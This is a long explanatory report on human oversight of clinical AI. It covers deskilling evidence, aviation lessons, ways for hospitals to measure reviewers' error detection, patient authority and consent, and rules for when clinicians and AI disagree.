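In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before the centres introduced software that highlights polyps and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all the centres, but by very different amounts. Sánchez notes that a change in the mix of patients or the season could also explain the fall.

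A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
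| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group of doctors performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The AI helped inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they did not clearly learn from it.

The two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The fall in the Polish doctors' performance may therefore reflect a habit of waiting for the software rather than a lasting loss of ability. Pedersen and colleagues' results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a modest decline, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Hospitals have good reason to measure whether doctors' skills decline,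 although they don't yet have grounds to assume that they will.

#### Lessons from aviation

Airlines have faced this problem for longer. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by clinicians and flight safety specialists, describes how automation made flying safer but left some pilots slow to notice when it failed. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the automatic throttle to control their speed while landing in San Francisco, without realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed.

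Ong and colleagues recommend several practices for hospitals:

- Clinicians do some cases without AI, as pilots fly manually when the workload is low and the weather is good.
- Hospitals benchmark clinicians as well as software. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme already does this with the people who grade its photographs.
- Teams practise in simulations where the AI fails, and discuss afterwards when they trusted it and why. EU rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years.
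- Where AI has become routine, unannounced breaks from it show whether staff can work safely without it.
- A clinician who no longer understands what the system is doing reduces the automation step by step, or turns it off.

Trainees may never learn to do a task that the software already performs. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they are competent in the basics.

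The comparison with aviation is limited because patients vary more than standardised aircraft, and health care often lacks aviation's central, well-funded safety bodies. Pilots are also barred from using automatic landing systems beyond defined limits, such as a maximum crosswind, whereas a language model may confidently answer a question far outside its competence. Ong and colleagues offer these practices as transferable principles but have not tested them in hospitals. Hospitals could still start with unaided cases, which take little effort and also show how well clinicians perform alone. A hospital needs to know this before it can tell whether the AI is helping.

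### Measuring *d* and *f* locally

Published values of *d* and *f* come from other clinicians, using other tools, usually on far more errors than a ward would see. A hospital can estimate its own with test cases:

1. Collect past cases in which the hospital knows the right answer, from a biopsy, follow-up or an expert panel. Run the current version of the tool on them and keep its real mistakes, since invented ones may be easier to spot.
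2. Mix these cases into the reviewers' normal work, with errors about as common as in real use. People who expect every second output to be wrong will look harder than they do on an ordinary day.
3. Tell staff that the tests happen, but not which cases they are. Block every test case from triggering a real order or message.
4. Count the wrong outputs that reviewers corrected and divide by all the wrong outputs to get *d*. Count the right outputs that they made wrong and divide by all the right outputs to get *f*.
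5. Repeat the test after a software update or a change in staffing.

If live test cases would be too risky or disruptive, reviewers can work through the same cases in a separate session. The results will probably overstate how well they catch errors in live work, because they will have fewer interruptions.

The test needs a lot of cases. Suppose reviewers correct 25 of 50 wrong outputs (*d* = 50%) and spoil 8 of 400 right ones (*f* = 2%). These estimates match the earlier example, but the true value of *d*/*f* could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 52. At a 4% error rate, *d*/*f* must be 24 to break even, so a sample this size can't show whether the review helps. It would be enough to identify a review that is clearly failing, such as one with a *d*/*f* of 3. A department should pool the results of all its reviewers and be very cautious about judging one person on a handful of cases.

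A hospital that uses sequential reading already has much of this information in its records. It still needs the true answer for a random sample of cases, including those where everyone agreed, because checking only the disagreements would be misleading. In the CORA study, physicians had initially been right in 48 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and they kept their answer in 65% of those. They had initially been wrong in the other 44 and corrected none of them, so *d* was only 34%.

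### When a reviewer fails the test

If one reviewer does much worse than colleagues on the same cases, training or a different assignment may be enough. If most reviewers fail, the fault is probably in the task, and repeating some of the cases under different conditions helps to find it. Reviewers who catch the errors when they have unlimited time need more time on the ward, and those who catch them only after seeing the trend in the laboratory results need a screen that shows it. Others may say afterwards that they noticed the error but let it pass, and the hospital should then find out what they thought would happen if they objected.

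Suppose that pharmacists check 1,000 AI-drafted doses a week, spending one minute on each, and that 30 of the doses are wrong. A test shows that the pharmacists correct 30% of the wrong doses and introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones, so each week they fix nine errors and create about ten. With two minutes per dose, they correct 70% of the wrong doses and still introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones, so they fix 21 errors and create about ten.

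| Option | Hours per week | Errors fixed | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every dose for one minute | 17 | 9 | 10 |
| Check every dose for two minutes | 33 | 21 | 10 |
| Check only the 250 riskiest doses, for two minutes each | 8 | 17 | 2 |

The last row assumes that 24 of the 30 errors are among the 250 riskiest doses, for example those of drugs that the kidneys clear. Checking only these 250 takes half the time of the current review and removes more errors on balance than checking every dose carefully, because the pharmacists have fewer chances to change a correct dose to a wrong one. But the other 750 doses, which include six errors, would take effect without anyone's approval. This would move the system from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, so the hospital must first check that the law and the product's terms allow it.

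Sometimes the reviewers can't judge the task themselves, even with more time or a better screen, and the hospital has to change the arrangement. It can send the outputs to a specialist who can judge them, have clinicians record their own decision before they see the output, limit the tool to cases where its errors do little harm, or stop using it. If the AI makes fewer errors alone and the rules permit it, the hospital can also accept the outputs without reviewing each one and have the reviewers audit samples instead. It may have other good reasons to keep a clinician in charge of each decision, but it shouldn't count a review that has failed this test as protection against the AI's errors.

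## What human authority is for, and when it is worth having

Catching the AI's errors is only one purpose of human authority. In the passages on control that Hille and colleagues coded, the most common stated purposes were keeping a system in line with ethical or legal norms (23 passages) and making it possible to hold someone responsible (22). A clinician can serve either purpose without being more accurate than the software. A hospital whose reviewers have failed the error test therefore still has to ask what else their authority does for patients, and what patients give up for it.

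### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

According to *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Pellegrino held that clinical judgement must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. More accurate software can help with the first question and often the second, but the third also depends on what the patient wants.

Suppose a woman of 82 needs a new heart valve. The software predicts that surgery gives her the best chance of living another five years, but with a 20% risk of dying around the time of the operation. She looks after a husband with dementia and would rather have one fairly reliable year at home with him than risk dying next month. Declining the operation is then a good decision, even though the software's prediction is correct.

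Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that the clinician's lasting role is to take responsibility for the risk of acting under uncertainty. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and trials often leave out people with several illnesses or unusual goals. A good doctor sometimes departs from the technically correct answer, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

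The reasons in their argument don't all support a clinician's final say equally well. The need to weigh values mainly supports the patient's authority, because the values are the patient's. Software can ask about them, and doctors can get them wrong. In the survey *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, concerns about autonomy and personal needs came up more often in comments on doctors (125) than in comments on AI (69). This shows that giving a human the final say doesn't guarantee that patients are heard. It doesn't show that AI does better, because people have had more chances to be disappointed by doctors.

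Accepting risk on a patient's behalf matters most when the patient is unconscious and nobody knows their wishes. A person then has to do it, though that person might be a committee member who approved a rule months earlier.

Explaining recommendations to patients is a weaker reason for human authority, because software can do that at length and at any hour. A clinician can also explain why the plan suits this patient, and can change it if the patient's reply reveals a problem. These benefits are lost if the clinician only passes on the software's conclusion.

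Parsons and Rodman claim that clinicians who own a decision, and will answer for its result, weigh options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". Such clinicians may also consider which choice would preserve the relationship if things go badly. The claim is partly empirical, and the evidence on jurors suggests that fear of blame can also push doctors towards following every alarm. Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. Their argument therefore supports giving clinicians fewer decisions, with time to make them properly, and gives little support to having them sign off hundreds of outputs a day.

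The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO are stricter. Mussie (2026), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, quotes WHO's position that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, people should make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment, and should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. Taken literally, the UNESCO rule would exclude the NHS services in which DERM discharges patients on its own. Both positions carry moral and political weight, but neither is evidence that patients do better under them, and "full control" is as vague as "meaningful human control". Mussie takes "full control" to mean that practitioners must be able to interpret, question and override an output, not merely be present.

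*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* sets out a similar position as five requirements: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces automation on clinicians, outputs are traceable and explainable, patients know about the AI, and clinicians keep their authority. It also holds that clinicians fail in a professional duty if they refuse, without justification, to use a tool shown to reduce errors.

### Patients as partners in reading the output

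If the values are the patient's, the patient might also help to judge the AI's output. Salloch and Eriksen propose this in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work on Kant. In ordinary shared decision-making, the doctor explains the options and the patient states preferences. Salloch and Eriksen want patients to be "fellow workers" who also question what the output means and whether it fits their case.

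One of their examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Suppose a patient's score is high because three surgeons prescribed painkillers after three operations. If the patient learns why the score is high, they can easily explain the prescriptions. But a doctor who trusts the score over the patient may deny them pain relief and even take their protest as a further sign of misuse.

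The patient's questions could also improve the doctor's reasoning. Salloch and Eriksen cite research in which people reasoned more carefully when they knew they would have to give reasons but didn't know what kind. They hope that a patient who asks "why do you agree with it?" will reduce the doctor's automation bias. This is plausible but untested, and they acknowledge that earlier attempts to make clinicians more accountable did little to reduce the bias.

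Salloch and Eriksen let the demands on patients vary with the patient and the setting, in answer to the objection that joining in the reasoning asks too much of sick people. They also insist that patients who join in take on no liability for the result. Where no patient is present, as when a laboratory reads a slide, patients can contribute only beforehand, through representatives who help decide whether and how the hospital uses the tool.

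### The case for relying less on clinicians

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators and hospitals expect too much of individual clinicians. Part of the problem, Price explains in *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (2024), is that people want different things from the human in the loop. A system designer may want greater accuracy. Patients may want someone to put their outcome first or protect their dignity, while physicians may want to keep their jobs and prestige. These conflicts can go unnoticed unless someone specifies the human's role.

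Clinicians' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the role works. In the interviews for *Many roads lead to Rome*, almost all the physicians wanted final responsibility to stay with a physician, but feeling in control mattered more to them than having control.

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, adds that physicians are poorly prepared to make AI safe, which fits the evidence on reviewers. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports Price's view that, in the short term, hospitals should give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and support. In the long term, Price says, regulators should have AI tested as an independent tool that works with little clinical oversight, and experts should then audit random samples of its work. A manufacturer facing such a test couldn't rely on doctors to make up for the software's weaknesses.

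This plan needs someone to notice errors that the clinician no longer looks for. Price's *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* gives reasons to doubt that this will happen: AI errors often go unnoticed, poor performance in particular groups falls outside regular reporting, and a hospital that discovers a problem has no obvious way to tell others. A hospital that removes its reviewers before it has working audits could be left with no effective check.

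#### The Lancet viewpoint

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a more political case in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint published in The Lancet in June 2026. According to Pakenham-Walsh's summary, they regard human-in-the-loop oversight as more symbolic than protective, for three connected reasons. AI can amplify existing inequities on a huge scale. A single, supposedly neutral reviewer may miss harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly.

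A clinician can easily miss a tool's errors when they are concentrated in a small group of patients. Suppose a skin tool misses 5% of cancers overall but 20% in older women with dark skin, who make up 1% of referrals. A dermatologist who reviews 100 cases a week sees about one such woman, and she probably doesn't have cancer. The dermatologist could work for years without noticing the pattern. As with the sepsis model that missed two thirds of episodes, finding the problem takes pooled data, or people from the affected group comparing their experiences.

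Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three alternatives:

- Co-reasoning, in which the AI is one voice in a clinical discussion. This resembles Salloch and Eriksen's proposal, and it also takes time, which clinicians lack according to the viewpoint itself.
- Governance owned by the community, with authority to suspend a harmful system. This would give power to the people who bear the harm, but they would need access to the data and help in analysing it.
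- Liability that falls more heavily on the organisations that design and deploy the tools. These organisations control staffing and testing, so this fits the principle that answerability should match power.

The last two could work alongside a clinician's final say. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) also wants responsibility to rest on institutional validation and explainability, so that better average results don't hide systematic harm to minorities. But Berz keeps the clinician as the legally accountable decision-maker.

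#### Settings with few clinicians

A rule that a specialist must check every output can work only where a specialist is available. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price observes that a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's job loses its value if an ophthalmologist must double-check it. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that in many poorer countries, oversight that depends on people always being available is unrealistic and may even add to the risk.

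Suppose 10,000 people in a district have diabetes, and 1,000 of them have eye disease that needs treatment. If a specialist confirms every result, screening reaches 2,000 people a year and finds 95% of the disease among them, or 190 cases. Software alone reaches all 10,000 and finds 87% of the disease, or 870 cases. That is more than four times as many people who could lose their sight. But the software also refers about 900 people without the disease, and if local specialists can see only 500 patients a year, many of the extra diagnoses will not lead to treatment.

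The argument also depends on the software working for local patients. Mussie warns that developers often train models on data that represent African patients poorly, and that busy staff may come to rely on the outputs routinely. Staff then still formally check the outputs, but authority moves away from the people who know the patient, which Mussie calls "relational displacement". Penda Health's trials show that a network of clinics in a city like Nairobi can test a tool on its own patients. They don't show how patients would fare with the AI alone, because clinical officers made every decision.

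#### Emergencies

In a 2019 paper on surgical robots, Ficuciello and colleagues argue for giving up control in some emergencies. This is a minority view. Hille and colleagues classed 59 passages as supportive of meaningful human control as a guiding principle and only 6 as critical. But medicine already accepts something similar in implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when they detect a dangerous rhythm, without waiting for anyone's approval, because the patient could die in the meantime.

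People exercise authority over the defibrillator in advance, when the patient agrees to the implant and a doctor programs when it should fire. The case for giving up control in the moment is strong when waiting would do more harm than the machine's errors and people have already set narrow limits. It is much weaker for the gentamicin pause, because 20 minutes is enough time to page a doctor. Ficuciello and colleagues also suggest that patients may need to know when a surgeon can override the robot, particularly while there is little reliable data on how such robots behave.

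### What patients and the public want

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 12,650 of them answered a question on who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate.

| Preferred arrangement | All | Global North | Global South |
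|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Both, with physicians making the final decision | 72.9% | 75.3% | 68.6% |
| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Both, with AI making the final decision | 2.5% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| AI alone | 4.4% | 2.6% | 7.7% |

Patients in the Global South were three times as likely to choose AI alone, but more than two thirds of them still wanted a physician to have the final say. Everyone in the survey had already reached a hospital, so the results don't cover people with no doctor to choose. The hospitals also recruited whoever was willing, in 2023, when the public had much less experience of AI.

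Smaller studies had similar results. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed. But 48% also wanted AI to check doctors' judgement, while 20% did not. In the focus groups for *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all but three participants would choose a radiology practice that used AI to investigate a suspected serious illness, provided physicians made the final diagnosis. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviewed nine studies and found that most patients wanted physicians to use AI as a support. In one of them, 166 of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening to either a physician or AI alone. But some patients would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

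Experiments suggest that people prefer humans to AI not only because they mistakenly believe humans are more accurate. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment that offered people a free stress diagnosis. When a human would provide it, 40% enrolled, but only 26% did when a computer would, although the researchers stated the same accuracy for both. In another experiment, with 1,762 US adults, describing a physician as using AI reduced trust and willingness to seek care. Patients in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of consent before surgery, preferred less accurate information from a doctor to better information from AI alone.

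These results may reflect a prejudice that leads people to worse care, or a reasonable wish for someone who will pay attention and answer for the outcome. The studies can't distinguish between the two. Most also measured attitudes to a doctor's involvement without specifying any drawbacks, and a patient who wants a doctor to have the final say may not want it if it means waiting six months.

When Busch and colleagues did ask about trade-offs, patients were more divided. About 70% preferred an accurate AI with understandable reasoning to a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't follow, while 30% chose the more accurate one. When asked about errors, 46% preferred an AI that misses almost nothing but often gives false alarms, and 36% preferred one that almost never gives false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. A hospital that assumes every patient fears a missed disease more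 than a false alarm would misjudge many of them.

### The patient's own authority

Busch and colleagues' question about diagnosis offered no option that gave patients the final say. Yet patients decide whether to accept treatment, and one participant in the survey on trust wrote of risk calculators, "in the end, I want to decide". *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) names three safeguards for patients: the rights to know about the AI, to choose and contest its role, and to have meaningful human involvement.

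#### Being told

Yu wants patients to learn what the AI does in their care and which decisions remain under human control, since "we use AI" tells them almost nothing. This needn't mean a form for every algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends telling patients when AI meaningfully influences diagnosis, prognosis, treatment or counselling, or when a chatbot deals with them directly. (Italian law already requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care.)

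*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* suggests a conversation of 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says one sentence about the AI, then gives a 30-second summary of its purpose and limitations, with a link for patients who want more. The patient then explains in their own words what the AI adds and what its limits are. The suggested sentence tells patients that AI will assist their clinician and that a human remains responsible, which would mislead patients in an AI-only pathway. A clinic with an autonomous retinal reader should say something closer to "Software will grade your photographs, and no doctor will look at them unless it finds a problem or you ask."

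Notice also differs from consent. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that official guidance on software that writes clinical notes specified notice more consistently than consent. Australian guidance, for example, allows posters in the waiting room. Patients who read a poster learn that AI is present but don't get a moment to decide about it. The study also found that nobody had fully assigned the work that a refusal creates.

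#### Refusing

A hospital's duty to a patient who refuses AI depends on what they are refusing. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) distinguish a claim to keep AI out of one's care from a claim that the hospital must provide that care another way. The first claim is strong when it protects private data or prevents an important automated decision. The second is weaker because meeting it takes staff and time that other patients need.

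Temsah and colleagues advise clinicians to find out first what the patient objects to. Someone who says "no AI" may only want to keep their records away from an outside company, and may not mind the hospital's own alerts. The clinician then explains which uses can be avoided and what the alternatives involve, such as a slower review, and documents what they agree on. Temsah and colleagues also warn against treating refusal as ignorance, because a patient from a group that developers left out of their test data may have good reason to doubt the tool.

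In their view, hospitals needn't run a full parallel service without AI. That is reasonable for a tool that searches the notes, because the tool may be impossible to separate from ordinary work. It is harder to accept when software decides alone, because a patient with no alternative can refuse only by going without care. A respondent to *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a British survey, wrote that without an equally available option "it's not really a right that can be enacted". Another asked what would happen if nobody was available to report scans by hand, or if people had lost the skill.

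A clinic can calculate how many refusals it can honour. The rural clinic's ophthalmologist has time to read 160 photographs each fortnight and, with software grading first, needs to read about 106. About 65 of the 600 patients could refuse the software before the ophthalmologist's day was full, since it would have referred some of them to the ophthalmologist anyway. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 6.6% wanted physicians alone. If the same share refused here, that would be about 40 people, and the clinic could honour their refusals provided that the ophthalmologist keeps the time free and the receptionist knows how to book it. If 100 people refused, some would have to wait, and the clinic should tell them so before they choose.

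#### Contesting a result and reaching a human

A patient may accept the use of software and still doubt its result. To contest the result, they have to know that software produced it and whom to ask. That person must be able to examine the original evidence, hear what the patient has noticed, and change the result. A receptionist who only reads a "no disease" grade back to a caller with blurred vision has not reviewed it. Yu adds that the reviewer must also be able to suspend or reverse the consequences. At the eye clinic, that could mean cancelling the one-year interval and booking an examination.

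None of these safeguards works equally well for everyone. Explaining AI to a patient in a life-threatening emergency may take time they don't have, so Yu accepts exceptions that depend on the risk but doesn't let safety automatically override autonomy. Unconscious patients and young children need someone to act for them, and a teenager may accept a tool that a parent rejects. Families can also have authority that a consent form doesn't show. Mussie describes research in Ethiopia in which family involvement in the care of older people could outweigh both the patient's preference and the practitioner's recommendation. A clinic should ask how its own patients make decisions before it designs an opt-out for individuals.

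### Consulting people and recording what they disagree about

A clinic can't learn from surveys how its own patients would weigh a doctor's check against a long wait, so it has to ask them. A small clinic could complete the following steps in a few weeks without special software.

1. Invite the people who would live with the result. They include patients and carers, people who currently get no care, groups on whom nobody has tested the tool properly, reviewers from the busiest shift, and the staff who would handle refusals. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, interviewed or surveyed 20 people in the UK, 17 of them from minority or marginalised groups, who feared that disability, language, cost or a lack of technical skill would exclude people. The same barriers can exclude them from a consultation, so the clinic may need interpreters, home visits and payment for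 people's time.
2. Remove any option that the law or the product's terms forbid.
3. Show everyone the local figures: how long patients wait now, and how many errors the AI and the reviewers make. Where the figures for a group are too small to trust, admit it.
4. Ask people to choose between outcomes. "Do you want human oversight?" will get a yes from nearly everyone.
5. Collect individual answers before any discussion, since patients may hesitate to contradict a consultant in the room.

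For the rural clinic, the choices might look like this.

| Trade-off | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| A doctor's check or a prompt result | Should software grade all 600 photographs now, or should a doctor read 160 while the rest wait? |
| Missed disease or false alarms | How many unnecessary appointments would you accept to find one more person with eye disease? |
| Accuracy or reasons | Would you accept a more accurate grade that nobody can explain to you? |
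| One patient's choice or another's time | If opting out takes a doctor's time from others, should there be a limit? |
| Average benefit or equal benefit | Should we start now if we don't know how well the software works for some groups? |

The answers may still conflict. Suppose most patients want prompt results from software, but the ophthalmologist and several older patients believe nobody should learn from software alone that their eyes are healthy. The clinic should first separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If the older patients expect the software to miss more disease in people their age, the clinic can test that. If they would object even to perfect software, no test will settle the matter, and someone with the authority to decide has to choose.

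Salloch and Eriksen accept that such conflicts can remain after good-faith discussion, and support having representative bodies decide them at the level of the institution. Whoever decides should record the conflict in words that both sides accept as fair, so that a later reader doesn't mistake a contested choice for a consensus. The rural clinic's entry could be quite short:

- **Conflict:** Prompt results for all 600 patients, or a doctor's judgement before anyone hears "no disease".
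- **Agreed facts:** The ophthalmologist can read 160 photographs a fortnight. The software misses about eight people with disease in 600.
- **Still disputed:** Whether the software misses more disease in patients over 75. The clinic will check 300 of their photographs by March.
- **Decision:** Software grades first. The clinic's board decided this by five votes to two, after hearing from 40 patients.
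- **What the minority loses:** Most patients will hear "no disease" without a doctor having looked.
- **What the clinic offers them:** Anyone can ask for a doctor's reading, and the ophthalmologist keeps time for 65 a fortnight.
- **Reasons to reopen the decision:** More than 65 requests in a fortnight, worse results in the over-75s, or a written request from any two members of the patient group.

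## Rules for when clinician and AI disagree

An entry like the rural clinic's settles a disagreement among people about the arrangement. Once the arrangement is running, clinicians will also disagree with the software's output for individual patients, perhaps often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, and their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Disagreements can also be more common among patients at higher risk. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* compared AI and human readings of heart ultrasound scans and found good agreement overall, but less in patients with several risk factors or established heart disease.

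Naming the person who decides doesn't tell that person what to do when the software disagrees. Without a rule, the outcome depends on who is on shift and what they fear being blamed for. The cardiologists in the same study most often said they would order more tests. Others would ask a colleague or go back through the records. These steps are sensible for one patient, but they take time and staff that a hospital may not have at night.

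### One patient and two recommendations

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three rules from the literature: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second physician. It tests each on an invented case. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding arrives at the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in a minor lung artery.

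An untreated clot in the lungs has a mortality of up to 30%. The usual treatment is anticoagulation, drugs that stop clots growing but make bleeding more likely. The evidence is mixed on whether clots as small as this one always need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the physician. PE-TER, a hypothetical AI system that has performed about as well as clinicians over five years of routine use, recommends full-dose anticoagulation. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

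### Deferring to the AI

Under a rule of deference, the clinician adopts the AI's recommendation whenever the two differ. Pozzi and colleagues find this position in two papers that reach it by different routes. Bjerring and Busch (2021) assume that the AI knows more and argue, in a passage Pozzi and colleagues quote, that a practitioner who meets her "epistemic obligation" will align her verdict with the AI's. But they regard this as a problem, because she will then violate "central tenets of patient-centered medicine". They are describing a conflict between two duties, not recommending deference.

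Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They don't assume that the AI is superior. They write that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice" because developers have probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts, so the dermatologist is in effect disagreeing with all of them. But they add that it is hard to decide how much weight to give the algorithm's answer without knowing how the algorithm reached it.

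The ear study gives some support for deferring to the AI. The published counts imply that the AI was right in at least 379 of the 499 disagreements, and that the clinicians' first answer was right in at most 46. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 disagreements. In the 104 where they rejected it, they ended with the right diagnosis only 33 times. Otology professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, and junior residents in 8 of 48. Some of the earlier evidence on reviewers also supports deference, as does a recent JAMA article summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). But in a survey cited in eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

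In the ear study, however, the clinician and the AI had the same image, and each image had a correct diagnosis. Neither is true in Dr Parker's case. PE-TER compares her patient with people who were stable and generally healthy, but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. Dr Parker has also examined the patient, who looks stable and is worried about anticoagulants after a bad experience with them. If Dr Parker defers to PE-TER, she exposes the patient to a risk she had good reasons to avoid, and she has to defend a decision whose reasons she can't reconstruct.

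Deferring to the AI is a reasonable default for narrow questions about an image or a signal, where the AI has all the relevant evidence and a good record on local patients. It is much less suitable for treatment decisions.

### Overruling the AI

Most official guidance takes the opposite position, that a human must be able to overrule the AI. Pozzi and colleagues cite the American Medical Association, the World Health Organization, the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI and Article 14 of the EU AI Act. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for health care, recommends that people overrule predictions "when necessary". The guidance doesn't specify when that is, so a clinician who simply dislikes algorithms could overrule a reliable one every time. This lack of detail is a fair criticism, although these documents mainly grant the power to overrule and were never meant as instructions for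 using it.

Overruling the AI is quick, catches some of its errors, and makes clear who is responsible for the result, but it can also cause harm. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of the Smiler roller coaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where in 2015 a person overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They note a lack of documented medical cases of this kind and consider the subject under-researched.

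If Dr Parker overrules PE-TER, the patient gets monitoring, which may well be right. But if she can only follow or dismiss the output, overruling it discards whatever PE-TER has detected. Pozzi and colleagues imagine that she instead reconsiders and prescribes a short course of anticoagulation, with a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. This could be a good plan, but she would need a medical reason for it. Lying halfway between the two recommendations isn't enough, since the patient could still bleed from a drug that turns out to be unnecessary.

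Overruling the AI works best when the clinician has a relevant fact the AI lacks. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, found that teams sometimes overruled advice that followed the guidelines, for legitimate reasons. The patient had another illness, had reacted badly to an earlier treatment or preferred a different option, and nobody had given the AI that information.

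### Asking a second physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" under which a second physician must give an opinion if a diagnostic AI contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician in charge. If the AI agrees, no further step is necessary.

One argument starts from disagreements between two physicians, who are peers with similar expertise and the same evidence, so each has reason to become less confident. They can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test. An AI can't take part in such an exchange. Tools that explain its workings give the physician something to interpret, but the interpretation depends partly on what the physician already believes. A good argument also doesn't change the AI's output, and if the physician could adjust the settings until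 the output looked sensible, it would no longer be a check. The physician therefore can't responsibly ignore the AI, but can't argue with it either.

Kempt and Nagel compare an AI's disagreement to that of a colleague with an excellent record who gives a dissenting opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it. The physician in charge couldn't simply adopt that opinion, because nobody is left to defend it or share responsibility for it. They wrote before doctors had language models that can discuss a case and respond to objections. But a confident physician may talk such a model out of a correct answer, so the model's agreement after an argument is weak evidence that the physician is right.

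They accept that the rule saves less time than using the AI alone, and that it doesn't apply when no doctor is available and the patient would otherwise get no diagnosis. The rule works only if physicians make their own diagnosis first. In a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they concede that a physician might look at the AI's answer first and "reverse-engineer" a matching one. Sequential reading, in which the physician makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, would make that harder.

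Pozzi and colleagues raise two objections to consulting a colleague in Dr Parker's case. The first is that a lung clot needs prompt treatment, so waiting for the colleague could harm the patient. But if monitoring without any drug is a reasonable plan, so is spending ten minutes on the phone to a specialist. The objection would be decisive if the clot were large and the patient's blood pressure were falling. The second is that the colleague might recommend a third treatment, such as a drug to dissolve the clot, and leave Dr Parker more uncertain. That can happen, but the two doctors could at least discuss why they differ.

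The added workload may be a bigger obstacle. At the ear study's rate of disagreement, 100 cases would lead to about 38 requests for a second opinion. The rule suits hospitals where a suitably skilled colleague is on duty and the tool disagrees with the clinician only occasionally.

### Why neither side should count as an authority

Pozzi and colleagues say that all three rules are ways of finding someone or something whose word should settle the matter. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition of epistemic authority, in which an authority's word is both a piece of evidence and a "second-order, preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence". For example, someone who asks a pharmacist whether two drugs are safe together normally stops comparing the leaflets once the pharmacist has answered.

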